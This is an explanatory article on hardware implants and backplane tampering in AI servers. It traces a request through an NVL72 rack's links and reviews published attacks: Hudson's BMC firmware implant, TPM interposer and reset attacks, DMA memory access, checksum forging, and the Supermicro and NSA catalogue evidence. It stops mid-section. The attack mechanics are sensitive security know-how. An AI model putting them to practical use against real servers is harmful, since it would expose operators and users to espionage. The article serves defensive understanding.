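# Hardware implants and backplane tampering in AI servers

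## What is an AI server made of, and what messages pass between its parts?

A hardware implant is a part that someone secretly adds to, or swaps into, a finished electronic system to spy on it or change its behaviour. It can be a chip on a circuit board, an altered connector or a modified cable. Backplane tampering is similar interference with the backplane, the board or cable assembly that joins the separate boards or trays of a server or rack. Security engineers have long discussed both in ordinary servers and game consoles. AI servers raise the same concern on a larger scale, because one model often runs across dozens of chips that constantly exchange data over the copper connections between them.

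An AI server has the parts of an ordinary server and a few more. The host processor (CPU) runs the operating system and assigns work, and host memory holds the programs and data the CPU is using. Accelerators, which are processors built for AI calculations, do nearly all of the arithmetic. The most common kind is the GPU, which was originally a graphics chip. Network cards connect the server to the rest of the data centre. A small separate computer, the baseboard management controller (BMC), lets administrators control the server remotely. All of these parts sit on boards. A board is a printed circuit board with its components mounted on it. Copper tracks on and inside the board, called traces, carry signals and power.

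A good current example is NVIDIA's Vera Rubin NVL72, a cabinet-sized machine with 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs. NVIDIA (2026) announced on 31 May that the platform was ramping into full production. *엔비디아 베라 루빈 '폭풍 출하'…한국산 HBM4도 '불티'* (박, 2026) reports that monthly shipments had passed 1,000 racks by early December.

### One request, link by link

Suppose an office worker types "Pay the plumber's invoice of £200" to an AI assistant that can make payments, and the assistant's model runs on such a rack.

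The message arrives at a network card at the front of one of the rack's trays. In NVIDIA's reference design, this card is a BlueField-4, which packages a network chip with its own processor and handles up to 800 gigabits per second (Gb/s). Most of the largest cloud companies will probably install their own cards instead, according to *Vera Rubin*, a hardware analysis from the newsletter SemiAnalysis (Chu, Patel and Nishball, 2026).

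The message travels from the card to the CPU over PCIe, the standard link for attaching cards and drives to a processor. A PCIe link has parallel lanes, each of which moves 64 Gb/s in each direction in the sixth generation. The CPU writes the message to host memory and reads it back, probably several times, while software unwraps the network packets, decrypts the text and cuts it into tokens, the numbered word fragments that a language model takes as input. Unless the machine encrypts its memory, the text about the plumber's £200 crosses the memory bus unencrypted.

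The CPU then passes the tokens to a GPU. In the NVL72 they cross NVLink-C2C, NVIDIA's own chip-to-chip link. Many other servers use PCIe instead. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2026) examines one such server, which has AMD processors and eight of NVIDIA's older H100 accelerators. NVIDIA lists NVLink-C2C at 1,800 gigabytes per second (GB/s) and a Rubin GPU's PCIe interface at 256 GB/s, counting both directions.

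The GPU processes the tokens using the model's weights, the numbers fixed by training. It reads the weights from high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips in the same package as the GPU. A large model does not fit in one GPU's memory, so several GPUs share the work and send each other intermediate results over NVLink, the link between accelerators. Mixture-of-experts models add to this traffic because they contain many sub-networks, called "experts", and send each token to a few of them, which may be on different GPUs. Data from the plumber's invoice may therefore pass through the rack's backplane many times before the model produces the first word of its answer.

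The model generates the answer one token at a time, and the answer returns by the same route, through NVLink-C2C, the CPU, host memory, PCIe and the network card. Data derived from the conversation may remain in the server, because intermediate results for every token are kept in the KV cache to avoid recomputing earlier text. The NVL72 can move this cache from GPU memory to host memory, which sends the data across NVLink-C2C and the memory bus again, some time after the message itself has passed through.

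The speeds in the table are NVIDIA's, mostly from its June 2026 datasheet, in which NVIDIA marks the specifications as preliminary maximums.

| Link | What it joins | Stated speed | Where it runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Front-end network | Data centre and tray | 800 Gb/s | Network card at the front of the tray |
| PCIe, sixth generation | CPU and cards; in many servers also CPU and GPU | 256 GB/s for one GPU's interface | Boards and connectors |
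| Memory bus (LPDDR5X) | CPU and host memory | 1.2 TB/s per CPU | Processor board and memory sockets |
| NVLink-C2C | CPU and its two GPUs | 1.8 TB/s | Processor board |
| NVLink 6 | GPU and GPU, through switch chips | 3.6 TB/s per GPU | Processor board, backplane, switch tray |
| HBM4 | GPU and its own memory | 22 TB/s per GPU | Inside the GPU package |

The HBM4 figure may be optimistic for early machines. Chu and colleagues expect the first shipments to run at closer to 20 terabytes per second (TB/s; a terabyte is 1,000 gigabytes) because the memory makers have had trouble meeting NVIDIA's target.

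The table leaves out the management buses, for which the datasheet lists no speeds. These slow links connect the BMC, the security chip and the small memory chips that hold firmware, the low-level software that a processor loads when it starts. I²C, a common two-wire management bus, runs at 100 to 400 kilobits per second in its ordinary modes, more than ten million times slower than one GPU's NVLink connection. The management buses carry start-up code, settings, temperature readings and commands to reset or power down, and none of the plumber's message needs to pass over them. Some of what they carry controls how the fast chips behave. Gu and colleagues list the BMC as one route by which an attacker could reach a GPU's configuration. They also report that the setting that puts an NVIDIA GPU into its protected mode can be stored in a small memory chip attached to the GPU and takes effect at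 the next reset. The slow buses therefore deserve as much attention from a defender as the fast ones.

### Boards, connectors and backplane in the rack

The NVL72 consists of 18 compute trays and 9 switch trays, which are flat drawers that slide into the rack from the front. In its description of the Vera Rubin racks, NVIDIA counts 1.3 million components in the whole machine, including nearly 1,300 chips.

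Each compute tray has two processor boards at the back, each with one CPU, two GPUs and sockets for up to eight plug-in memory modules. Four narrow boards at the front hold two network cards each, which connect the GPUs to other racks. Next to them are the BlueField-4, a power board and the management modules. Between front and back is a midplane, an upright circuit board with connectors on both faces, which has the same role in the tray as the backplane has in the rack. Everything the network cards send to the CPUs goes through it. Chu and colleagues estimate that a PCIe signal crosses about 500 millimetres of circuit board between a processor board and the front of a network board. Along this path, the signal travels through copper and connectors outside any chip.

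In the previous generation, cables made many of these connections inside the tray. NVIDIA removed them because they were easily damaged during assembly, and says that the time to assemble a tray has fallen from nearly two hours to five minutes. The change probably makes tampering harder in one way and easier in another. An attacker can no longer swap a loose internal cable for a doctored one, and must alter a board or a connector instead. But anyone with access to the tray can presumably also take it apart within minutes.

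NVIDIA lets customers substitute their own designs for the BlueField-4, the power board and the management modules, and the large cloud companies usually have their own management modules. The slow buses therefore end on boards that differ between buyers, while the processor boards and the midplane stay the same.

The backplane, which NVIDIA calls the spine, runs behind the trays. Each tray connects to it through blind-mate connectors, which engage when someone slides the tray into the rack, according to StorageReview. The spine's four cartridges together hold 5,000 copper cables, with a total length of more than two miles. Every GPU reaches every other GPU through the switch trays, so all NVLink traffic between trays crosses these cables, at up to 260 TB/s for the rack.

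Five thousand cables for 72 GPUs is about 70 per GPU, so if the traffic spreads evenly, one tapped cable would expose between one and two per cent of one GPU's exchanges with the others. That is still some 50 GB/s, and although an attacker would have to make sense of fragments, the content could be valuable. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, argue that encrypted connections between accelerators could help keep outsiders from a model's weights and training data.

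### What a board-level attacker can reach

The link to HBM is the only one in the table that stays entirely inside a chip package, so an attacker would have to open the package to reach its wires. Each Rubin GPU has eight HBM4 stacks, which makes 576 in a rack, as 박 notes. Gu and colleagues place attacks that open the package outside the threat model of NVIDIA's protected mode, arguing that dense wiring and protective layers make them difficult and likely to destroy the silicon. The difficulty of these attacks matters because a GPU has to hold code and data unencrypted in its memory to compute with them. The weights are safest from a board-level attacker while they are in HBM and become accessible when they leave the package, for instance when the machine loads a model through host memory.

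The literature distinguishes board-level attacks, which happen outside a chip's package, from chip-level trojans, which are inside it. A board-level attack adds, removes or exchanges components, or changes the traces between them. A chip-level trojan is a malicious change to the circuit inside a chip. In *SoK*, a survey of more than fifty attacks on circuit boards, Harrison, Jessurun and Tehranipoor say that a board-level attacker can reach only a chip's inputs and outputs, which include supply voltage, reset lines and electromagnetic fields. Disturbing a chip's power supply to make it skip an instruction is therefore a board-level attack, because the attacker doesn't alter the chip itself.

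Harrison and colleagues give two reasons why chips are much harder to attack than boards. First, the features an attacker must manipulate are between a hundred and a million times larger on a board than on a chip. A soldering iron and a microscope may be enough for a board, whereas a chip requires microprobing stations or focused ion beams, which cut and deposit material at microscopic scale. Second, it takes more work to find out what to change on a chip. They put the number of components on a board at tens to thousands, and the number of transistors on a chip at more than a billion. Both numbers are higher in AI hardware, but the gap remains. NVIDIA counts 17,000 components on one Vera Rubin processor board and 336 billion transistors in one Rubin GPU.

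A rival state might value the weights of a leading AI model at many times the price of a chip laboratory, so cost is a poor reason to ignore chip-level attacks on the servers that hold them. Many designers conclude that they can ignore such attacks. Harrison and colleagues cite Microsoft's Xbox One, whose designers treated every exposed pin on the board as a target but set aside chip tampering because it would cost an attacker more than several video games. Harrison and colleagues accept that powerful states make chip-level attacks realistic for the most critical systems. They still recommend treating the chip as the boundary of trust, because leaving the attacker no way in except through the silicon makes the attack more expensive.

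A swapped chip falls between the two categories. Removing one chip and soldering in another is a board-level change, but the replacement may contain any circuitry. A careful design therefore makes each important chip prove its identity before the others trust it.

An interposer is a device that sits between two components, so that their signals pass through it or someone can tap them there. Engineers use interposers openly to test memory and links, and an interposer is an implant only if someone installs it secretly. Chip designers also use the word for something unrelated, the silicon layer beneath a GPU and its HBM stacks.

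### How a message can be protected

*Encryption* scrambles a message, such as the plumber's invoice, with a secret key, so that a person who taps a trace sees only what looks like random data. It doesn't necessarily stop an attacker from changing the message. With some methods, flipping one bit of the scrambled data flips the same bit of the original, so an attacker who knows where the amount appears could turn £200 into £900 without being able to read the rest.

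*Integrity protection* detects that change. The sender computes a short tag from the message and a secret key, and the receiver repeats the calculation on the message it receives. If anyone has altered even one digit on the way, the tags don't match and the receiver rejects the message.

A correct tag does not show that the message is new. An attacker could record the scrambled order, tag included, and play it back the next day, and the plumber would receive a second £200. *Freshness* is the assurance that a message is not a replay. The two ends of a link can number their messages and reject any number they have already received. Freshness is harder to ensure for memory, because memory has to return old data whenever the processor requests it. The processor needs a way to check that the data returned is the latest version.

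A *trusted execution environment* (TEE) is a part of a processor meant to keep code and data safe even from the machine's operator. The assistant can work on the plumber's unencrypted invoice inside it. When the data leaves for host memory, an encryption engine in the CPU's memory controller encrypts it with a key specific to that customer's environment. NVIDIA extended the idea to GPUs with its Hopper generation, which includes the H100. The design assumes that the PCIe link between the CPU and GPU is hostile, so the CPU's driver software and the GPU agree on a shared secret and use it to derive the keys for their traffic. For the Vera Rubin rack, NVIDIA claims a single TEE that spans CPUs, GPUs and the links between them. Gu and colleagues analyzed the H100, used one GPU at a time, and found even that system hard to examine because so much of it is proprietary.

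*Attestation* is a signed report by hardware on its identity and the software it is running. NVIDIA burns a unique key into each GPU during manufacture, and the key that signs the report is derived from it. Before the office's software releases the invoice, it can request a report and compare it with the reference values NVIDIA publishes for genuine chips and firmware. Only components that can do cryptography can take part. Harrison and colleagues point out that power regulators, reset circuits and simple logic chips cannot, and an AI server's boards carry many of these parts.

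## How can an added part change a message on its way?

What an implant can do to a message depends on how it connects to the circuit. It can monitor a wire, join a shared bus as another device, sit in the path between two chips, overpower a signal, or replace an existing part.

A listening implant touches a trace without interrupting it. It can copy anything that crosses the trace unencrypted, such as an order to pay a plumber £200, but it can't change the order. The attacker also needs a way to get the copy out of the building. One low-power method is to use a retroreflector. This part varies how it reflects a radar beam in step with the signal on the wire, so someone at a distance can read the signal from the reflection. Harrison and colleagues describe experimental versions that worked on keyboards and the slower kinds of USB.

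An implant can send its own messages and read those of other devices when they share a bus, as they do on many management buses. Hackaday's *Building a Proof of Concept Hardware Implant* (2018) reports a demonstration on the management bus of a network card. A packet-capture program on the host computer did not show the packets involved.

An interposer gives the most control over messages because every message passes through it. It can pass a message on, alter it, drop it or send an old one instead. Harrison and colleagues cite researchers who put an interposer between a fingerprint sensor and its processor, which let them replay old fingerprints.

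An implant can overpower a signal by connecting to the wire alongside the legitimate chip and driving it harder than that chip does. This works best on simple signals, such as a reset line that an attacker only has to hold at zero volts. I²C is also easy to disturb, because any device on the bus may pull a wire down to zero and no device drives it up. An implant can therefore easily turn a one into a zero but can't easily do the reverse.

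A replacement part has all the access the original had. Harrison and colleagues describe a doctored smartphone screen that recorded the user's touches and sent false ones to the processor. A replacement must also do the original's job well enough to go unnoticed, which is easy when the original is a small memory chip and presumably infeasible when it is a GPU.

### Writing a program with zeros

In *Modchips of the State*, a talk at a hackers' conference in 2018, Trammell Hudson presented an implant that alters a BMC's firmware while the BMC is reading it. Two months earlier, Bloomberg had alleged that spies had hidden chips on server boards. Hudson said he didn't know whether that was true and wanted to find out whether it was possible.

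A BMC usually keeps its firmware in a small flash memory chip nearby and reads it over SPI, a simple and fairly slow serial link. On the board Hudson studied, the data passes through a tiny resistor between the two chips. He replaced the resistor with his implant, which therefore had only two contacts. The implant had no power supply or clock signal, so it drew power from the data signal and estimated the clock rate from the shortest pulses. It also had no access to the requests that the BMC sends to the flash chip, so it identified which part of the firmware was passing by matching headers in the data.

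With two contacts, the implant could only turn ones into zeros. It would disconnect the line for a moment, and the BMC would then read a zero.

Changing ones to zeros is enough to write a program if the original data is all ones, as it is in empty flash memory. An empty byte is 11111111. The letter "r" in standard computer text is 01110010, so the implant produces an "r" by changing the first, fifth, sixth and eighth bits to zeros. It can produce any other character in the same way.

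Most of the firmware contains no such blank material. Compressed data looks random, and a random byte can become an "r" only if it already has ones in the four places where "r" needs them. The chance of that is 1 in 16, and for ten such letters in a row it is 1 in 16¹⁰, or about one in a trillion. Hudson therefore chose the area where the BMC stores its settings, which holds about three megabytes and is mostly empty. As the BMC read this area, the implant inserted a short script among the files that set up the network, and the BMC then ran the script during its normal start-up.

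Hudson showed the attack live on an emulated BMC, where it succeeded about two times in three, compared with about one time in eight on real hardware. The failures rarely crashed the machine, and Hudson pointed out that the unreliability would help an attacker by making affected servers harder to identify. The implant was larger than the resistor it replaced, with a programmable chip hanging off the side. Hudson argued that a manufacturer could fit the same functions into the resistor's space, but he didn't build that version.

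The attack is hard to find by examining the flash chip, which still holds the genuine firmware because the change happens outside it. Rewriting or replacing the chip leaves the implant in place. NCC Group's *Much Ado About Hardware Implants* notes that if a BMC doesn't check its firmware cryptographically, an attacker could more easily rewrite the flash itself, but comparing the chip's contents with a clean copy would reveal the change. Harrison and colleagues think signature checks would stop Hudson's attack too. Hudson was less confident, because the settings area has to remain changeable, so the manufacturer can't sign it.

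Code on the BMC is valuable to an attacker because the BMC runs whenever the server has power, even with the main processor off. Hudson listed other useful capabilities that BMCs commonly have, including access to the flash chip that holds the host's firmware and, through PCIe, to host memory.

### Typing at an open console

During the same demonstration, Hudson pointed out an easier way into the BMC through its serial console, a text connection that engineers use for repairs. When the BMC finishes starting up, it prints a prompt to press Enter, and anyone who does so gets full administrator rights without a password. Hudson found the same behaviour on a server board from another large manufacturer.

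An implant wired to this console only has to send the Enter character and then commands. It doesn't need to alter a passing message or guess a clock rate, and it has none of the restrictions of the two-contact flash implant. Signed firmware doesn't prevent this, because the commands go to the manufacturer's genuine software. Harrison and colleagues describe a working example by Monta Elkins, who attached a very small microcontroller to the serial port of a commercial router. The microcontroller triggered a password reset and changed the firewall settings to let an attacker in from outside.

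The console lacks a password because its designers assumed that anyone connected to it was an authorised person standing at the machine. FitzPatrick, in *The Tao of Hardware* (2016), thought that implants typically exploit this sort of assumption, and that the simplest implant can often use one small point of trust between parts to undermine a whole system. AI server manufacturers can cheaply remove this weakness by adding a password or disabling the console.

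### Deceiving the security chip

Many computers have a trusted platform module (TPM), a small security chip that stores keys and keeps a record of the software the computer has started. Each program, before it starts the next one, calculates a hash of it, which is a short fingerprint that changes if the program changes. It sends this fingerprint, *m*, to the TPM. The TPM never simply overwrites its record, *r*. It calculates a new one from the old record and the fingerprint together:

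*r*(new) = hash(*r*(old), *m*)

Software can add steps to this chain but can't remove them. Only a reset of the TPM returns the record to its starting value. The TPM can sign the record for attestation, or release a disk key only if the record has the expected value.

A TPM is hard to break into, but the bus that connects it to the processor is much more exposed. *TPM Genie* (Boone, 2018) describes an interposer built for a TPM on an I²C bus. When the computer sends the fingerprint of a tampered program, the interposer replaces it with the fingerprint of the genuine one, so the TPM signs a report that the genuine program is running. The interposer could also replace the random numbers that the TPM supplies, which may let an attacker predict any encryption keys the computer makes from them. Some TPMs sit on a small plug-in card, and Boone estimated that a practised attacker could fit an interposer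 under such a card in seconds.

An attacker can also falsify the record without altering messages, by resetting the TPM and the computer separately. The design assumes that they always reset together. In *OSLO* (2007), Kauer held a TPM's reset line at zero volts while the computer kept running. This returned the record to its starting value, so an attacker could then send the TPM the fingerprints of approved software while running something else. Harrison and colleagues describe the reverse, in which an implant keeps the TPM running while the processor restarts. The implant blocks the first messages to the TPM, so the record from the previous, legitimate start remains.

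Werling, Zahin and Seifert (2025), in *Not Discrete Enough*, showed that the reset still works on two machines with TPMs of the current 2.0 standard. They rebuilt the expected record and obtained the key to a disk encrypted with Windows BitLocker, all in about ten minutes. They rated bus encryption as ineffective against the attack, because the attacker can take the list of fingerprints from the computer's own start-up log without reading the bus. Putting the TPM's functions inside the processor package helps, since it leaves no separate chip to reset. Requiring a PIN also protects a laptop, but it is awkward for a data centre that restarts thousands of servers without a person at each one.

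Another attack hides one message inside another. Certain TPM commands should come only from a trusted start-up routine, so a chip between the processor and the TPM blocks them when they come from anywhere else. Suppose a filter allows "File this note: PAY £900" because it is only a note. An implant between the filter and the receiver could make the receiver treat the words before the colon as an abandoned message and read "PAY £900" as a new one. According to Harrison and colleagues, researchers did this to TPMs on two kinds of bus by briefly disturbing a clock or control signal at the right moment. The implant didn't have to write any of the forbidden command, because the attacker's software had already supplied it.

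Winter and Dietrich, in *A Hijacker's Guide to the LPC Bus* (2011), reported that simple, inexpensive equipment was enough to actively manipulate one of these buses. *CPU to TPM Bus Protection Guidance* (2023), a draft from the Trusted Computing Group, which publishes the TPM standard, is about active attacks of this kind.

Harrison and colleagues used the same trick on time-triggered Ethernet, which carries urgent and ordinary traffic over the same equipment in systems such as aircraft. They sent a pulse of thousands of volts down one cable. The interference broke up an ordinary packet in transit on a neighbouring port, and the receiver accepted the rest as an urgent control message. But a pulse that large would be hard to produce from a part hidden on a board.

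### Reading and writing memory from a PCIe device

Network cards and other PCIe devices use direct memory access to move data to and from host memory, so the CPU doesn't spend time copying every byte. A malicious device can use the same access to read a plumber's invoice in host memory, or change the amount on it, without intercepting the message on its way in or out.

The NSA Playset, a hardware hackers' project to reproduce implants from a leaked American intelligence catalogue, demonstrated such an attack with an ordinary development kit. The device searched a Mac's memory for the code that checks passwords and altered it to accept any non-empty password. A later tool, PCILeech, does similar things faster, and security testers still use it.

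Older computers generally let any such device reach all of memory. Modern processors contain an input–output memory management unit (IOMMU), which checks each request against a table of the memory the device may use. If the software sets up the IOMMU correctly, which can be difficult, it confines a malicious card to its own area. Kauer found that an early AMD version had a gap during start-up. The processor first wrote the table to memory and then loaded it into the protection hardware, and a malicious device could change the table between the two steps.

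An IOMMU also can't protect data that a device is meant to handle. A network card is the first part of the server to receive the office worker's request, so a doctored card can read or alter anything in it that isn't encrypted. An interposer between a genuine card and the CPU could presumably label its own requests as the card's and receive the card's permissions. Harrison and colleagues add that an attack beyond the IOMMU, such as an interposer on the memory bus, bypasses it.

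### Why an ordinary checksum doesn't help

Most links have some form of error check, which one might expect to catch an altered message. Suppose the assistant's payment order is the text "PAY 200", and its checksum is the sum of the characters' standard code numbers, with 256 subtracted whenever the total reaches 256.

| Message | Code numbers | Sum | Checksum |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAY 200 | 80, 65, 89, 32, 50, 48, 48 | 412 | 156 |
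| PAY 900 | 80, 65, 89, 32, 57, 48, 48 | 419 | 163 |

If electrical noise turned the 2 into a 9, the receiver would add up the codes, get 163 instead of 156, and reject the message. An interposer can change the 2 to a 9 and also change the checksum to 163, so the receiver's sum matches and the altered order passes. Real links use better formulas, such as the cyclic redundancy check in PCIe, which catch far more accidental errors. But the formulas are public, so an attacker can recalculate the result as the sender does. NCC Group found that one older Dell BMC appeared to protect its firmware only with checksums. Kauer likewise pointed out that a plain hash on firmware updates would have given an attacker only the small extra task of recalculating it.

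A keyed authentication code, the tag described earlier under integrity protection, removes this option because an attacker without the secret key has to guess the code. An *n*-bit code has 2ⁿ possible values, and if the code is sound, they all look equally likely to the attacker. A guess therefore passes with a probability of about 2⁻ⁿ, which is one in 4.3 billion for a 32-bit code and about one in 3.4 × 10³⁸ for a 128-bit code.

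Faster links need longer codes because they let an attacker make more guesses. For an *n*-bit code, the chance of success after *q* guesses is roughly *q* × 2⁻ⁿ while that value is small. At a thousand guesses a second, an attacker could expect to forge a 16-bit code in about a minute. A 64-bit code would take nearly 600 years, even at a billion guesses a second. Guessing is harder still if the receiver closes the link after a few bad codes.

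These odds apply only if the receiver leaks no information about the correct code. The Xbox 360's cryptography was adequate, but the console compared a stored code with the correct one byte by byte and stopped at the first difference. An attacker could therefore tell from a slightly longer wait that one more byte was right. For a 16-byte code, this reduces the work from about 2¹²⁸ guesses to at most 16 × 256, or 4,096. Harrison and colleagues report that a microcontroller on the console's board could get past the check within a day.

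### What limits an implant

Connecting, powering and hiding an added part are harder than fitting it into the available space, so space probably isn't the decisive constraint on slow buses. The part in Bloomberg's pictures measured about 1 by 2 millimetres and had six pins, according to Light Blue Touchpaper's *Making sense of the Supermicro motherboard attack*. Hudson estimated that about a hundred simple processor cores would fit in the area of the resistor he replaced, but his two-contact design shows the difficulty of finding enough contacts and power. The network-card demonstration that Hackaday covered used a development board, and an attacker would still have to add a small chip to the card without making it conspicuous.

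Link speed is a much greater obstacle. One bit on a 400-kilobit-per-second I²C bus lasts 2.5 microseconds, during which a cheap microcontroller running at 100 megahertz completes 250 clock cycles. On one lane of sixth-generation PCIe, 640 bits pass during just one of those cycles. An implant for such a link needs specialised high-speed circuits, a proper power supply and a way to shed heat. The small amount of power in a data signal would almost certainly not be enough.

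At these speeds, even touching the wire can spoil the signal. A sixth-generation PCIe lane sends two bits at a time as one of four voltage levels. Each level lasts about 31 trillionths of a second, during which the signal travels roughly five millimetres along a trace. A side branch of similar length sends back an echo that overlaps with the next level, and the receiver may be unable to tell the four levels apart.

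PCIe links also go through training when they start. Training sets the speed and the number of lanes, and adjusts the transmitters and receivers at both ends to suit the copper between them. This adjustment may compensate for a small disturbance that is present from the start, but a larger one may make the link run slower, use fewer lanes or fail to start. An implant that connects after training changes the path and could cause a burst of errors. An interposer that receives and resends the signal avoids some of these problems by training separately with each end. Legitimate chips called retimers already do this on long PCIe paths, but an attacker would have to find room and power for such a chip.

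PCIe can tolerate the short delay a retimer adds. An interposer that has to find and rewrite a particular message may need longer, because it has to recognise the message before the part to be changed has passed. It may also have access to only some of the message, since PCIe spreads data over as many as 16 lanes. An implant on one lane would often have to correct a checksum travelling on another. A single cable on the NVL72's backplane carries only a small share of one GPU's traffic, but even that is more than an implant that only records could store for long, so it would have to select what to keep.

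Attackers can sometimes use a slow bus to get around the speed of a fast chip. The Xbox 360's processor ran too quickly for hobbyists' implants to disturb its reset line at exactly the right moment. Harrison and colleagues explain that the attackers slowed the processor by sending I²C commands to the chip that controlled its clock. A brief pulse on the reset line then made the console accept software it should have rejected.

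### Which links have people attacked in public?

| Link | Typical speed | Public demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| Serial console | Very slow | Implant typed administrator commands |
| SPI, from flash to BMC | Tens of megabits per second or less | Hudson's implant altered firmware in transit |
| I²C and similar buses to a TPM | 100–400 Kb/s for ordinary I²C | Interposers replaced messages; implants split one message into two |
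| PCIe | Up to 64 Gb/s per lane | Malicious devices read and changed host memory |
| NVLink-class links and backplanes | 3.6 TB/s per GPU in the Vera Rubin NVL72 | None in Harrison and colleagues' survey |

In the PCIe attacks that Harrison and colleagues describe, a malicious device joins the link as an ordinary device and sends its own requests. None of those attacks rewrites another device's messages as they pass.

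A survey of more than fifty attacks names no public demonstration of altering messages in transit on an NVLink-class link or a server backplane. It covers circuit boards in general, so it may leave out relevant work on AI hardware. The gap could also exist because few independent researchers are likely to have an AI server rack to take apart.

The original Xbox showed that speed alone doesn't protect a bus. Microsoft sent a decryption key unencrypted between two chips because it assumed that the buses were too fast for amateurs to read. Hackers captured the key and published it, and some later implants altered the console's start-up code as the processor fetched it. Putting a connection inside a chip package protects it better. *TPM sniffing* explains that an external TPM's slow bus is easy to tap, while a connection inside the processor package is much harder to reach. NVLink traffic between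 the NVL72's trays doesn't have that protection, but altering it would still be far harder than attacking the Xbox, because each cable carries hundreds of gigabits a second and the added part would have to stay hidden in a working rack.

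## Has a hidden implant ever been found in a server?

Hudson and the researchers who attacked TPMs tampered with their own machines. The best-known claim that spies did something similar to customers' servers is Bloomberg's *The Big Hack* (2018), about Supermicro, a Californian maker of server boards. Bloomberg reported that in 2015 testers had found a chip on some of the company's boards that was little bigger than a grain of rice and was not part of the original design. Investigators reportedly concluded that the chip was added at subcontractors' factories in China and gave attackers a hidden way into any network containing an altered machine. Two officials told Bloomberg that people from a Chinese army unit were responsible. Bloomberg also said that Apple and Amazon had found such chips in equipment they had bought.

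Both companies and Supermicro denied it. *The Long Hack* (Tsai, 2021) quotes Bloomberg's later acknowledgement that all three called for a retraction and that US officials disputed the story. *That Bloomberg Supply-Chain-Hack Story*, by the security writer Schneier (2018), lists the US Department of Homeland Security and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre among those who denied it. Bloomberg stood by its reporting.

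Bloomberg never produced an altered board, or a photograph of one, that outsiders could examine. The chip pictures that ran with the story were apparently illustrations. Schneier considered such an attack plausible but didn't believe this one had happened. He argued that a photograph would already have appeared if someone had put malicious chips on boards in large numbers, and that there are easier and less obvious ways to put a backdoor into network equipment.

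The technical description is also too vague to test. "A hidden way into the network" could be a chip that sends commands to a serial console, or one that rewrites a BMC's firmware as Hudson's implant did. To tell these apart, an engineer would need to know at least which traces the chip touched and what it sent over them. The pictured part had six pins, which is enough for power, ground and the four signals of an SPI link, but also enough for I²C or a serial console. The published details fit several attacks that would work, but they don't let an engineer check whether any of them took place.

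### The 2021 follow-up

Bloomberg returned to the subject with more sources and a broader claim in *The Long Hack* (Robertson and Riley, 2021), which opened with three episodes. In 2010 the US Department of Defense found that code hidden in start-up chips was making thousands of its servers send military network data to China. In 2014 Intel discovered that hackers had got into its network through a server that downloaded malware from a supplier's update site. In 2015 the FBI warned several companies that Chinese operatives had concealed an extra chip in one manufacturer's servers.

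Only the 2015 episode involves an added part. The Pentagon case, as described, involves malicious firmware, and the Intel case is an ordinary software attack. Both would be serious if true, but they don't make the spy chip claim more likely, except by suggesting that someone was interested in Supermicro's customers.

Bloomberg's follow-up relied on 14 former law enforcement and intelligence officials for its account of a long federal inquiry into Supermicro's products. The passage, quoted in Schneier (2021), *Chinese Supply-Chain Attack on Computer Systems*, also describes an FBI counterintelligence investigation that began around 2012 and monitored a small group of the company's workers under warrants. Mike Quinn, a former executive at Cisco and Microsoft, said on the record that US Air Force officials had briefed him about added chips on Supermicro boards, according to Vumetric's *Chinese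 Supply-Chain Attack on Computer Systems* (2021). His account is second-hand, based on the briefing rather than on examining a chip himself. Supermicro said that investigators had never told it of any tampering. Hackett (2021), in *Bloomberg’s ‘big hack’ sequel only raises more questions*, was unconvinced by the follow-up.

The accounts of fourteen officials are hard to dismiss, and an investigation probably took place. But a mistaken suspicion can start an investigation, and people who know only part of a secret inquiry can easily confuse malicious firmware with a malicious chip. The companies' denials are also somewhat credible, because the companies had the servers and could inspect them. The allegation seems possible but remains unconfirmed.

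Lawfare's *Bloomberg's Groundbreaking Report on a Chinese Supply-Chain Attack*, written soon after Bloomberg's 2018 allegations, noted that its author knew of no earlier publicly documented case of foreign tampering with hardware during manufacturing.

### What the NSA's own documents show

There is better evidence that a government has tampered with servers on their way to customers. It comes from a leaked article in an internal newsletter of the National Security Agency (NSA), the American agency that intercepts communications. *Stealthy Techniques Can Crack Some of SIGINT's Hardest Targets* (2010), written by a manager in the unit responsible, describes how the agency intercepted shipments of servers, routers and similar equipment and took them to a secret location. Staff there carefully opened the packages, installed "beacon implants", repacked the equipment and sent it on for delivery.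 The manager called these some of the unit's most productive operations. In one case, a beacon contacted the NSA after several months, and the agency used it to survey the network.

The document leaves little doubt that the interceptions happened, but it doesn't show that staff added a part. A photograph in the article shows a "load station" implanting a beacon, and an account of the same photographs in Zeus News describes the beacon as firmware. Someone can install firmware through an ordinary connector without adding a component.

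The ANT catalogue, a list of spying tools available to the same unit, does contain added parts. According to GlyphSignal's *ANT catalog*, the German magazine *Der Spiegel* published 49 pages of it in December 2013, in a version from 2008–2009, and the source was probably someone other than Edward Snowden. Its clearest server example is IRONCHEF, designed for a Hewlett-Packard ProLiant server. IRONCHEF combined tampered start-up firmware with a hardware implant on the server's I²C bus. Both were installed while the server was in transit, and the implant had a two-way radio. If the server's owner removed the NSA's spying software, the agency's operators could use IRONCHEF to get back in, find out why the software was gone and reinstall it.

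The Register (2013) describes two more. GODSURGE attached to a debugging port in Dell's PowerEdge servers and gave full access to the machine. FIREWALK looked like a standard network socket, but it could copy the packets passing through it, insert its own data and send what it collected by radio. Of these devices, FIREWALK comes closest to an implant that alters messages, but it worked on network traffic entering and leaving the machine, not on the links between chips.

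According to the catalogue, the radio board for FIREWALK alone measured 16 by 16 millimetres, about 128 times the area of the part in Bloomberg's pictures. The NSA was working on smaller electronics at the time. Another page lists a computing core for implants, with a 400-megahertz processor and programmable logic. A miniature version of the core, for tight spaces, was due by June 2010.

The status lines on the catalogue's pages suggest that the NSA relied heavily on firmware. A firmware implant for Cisco firewalls is listed as "widely deployed", and another for Juniper firewalls as deployed on many targets. A third altered the start-up firmware of Dell servers, and a person without technical training could install it from a USB stick during an interception. IRONCHEF is listed only as "ready for immediate delivery". GINSU, a software tool for desktop computers fitted with a hardware implant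 called BULLDOZER, is listed as "deployed". Its page gives no separate status for BULLDOZER, but the NSA had probably used some added hardware in the field. The status lines support Schneier's point that a spy with access to a machine often has easier options than adding a chip.

All of this evidence comes from the attacker's side. It's strong evidence of what the NSA could do and good evidence of what it did, but neither document describes a customer opening a server and finding an implant.

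### The chip in the counterfeit switches

In autumn 2019 an IT company found that some of its Cisco network switches had stopped working after a software upgrade. The switches were suspected counterfeits. The security firm F-Secure took two of them apart and compared them with a genuine one. *The Fake Cisco* (Janushkevich, 2020) describes what the firm found.

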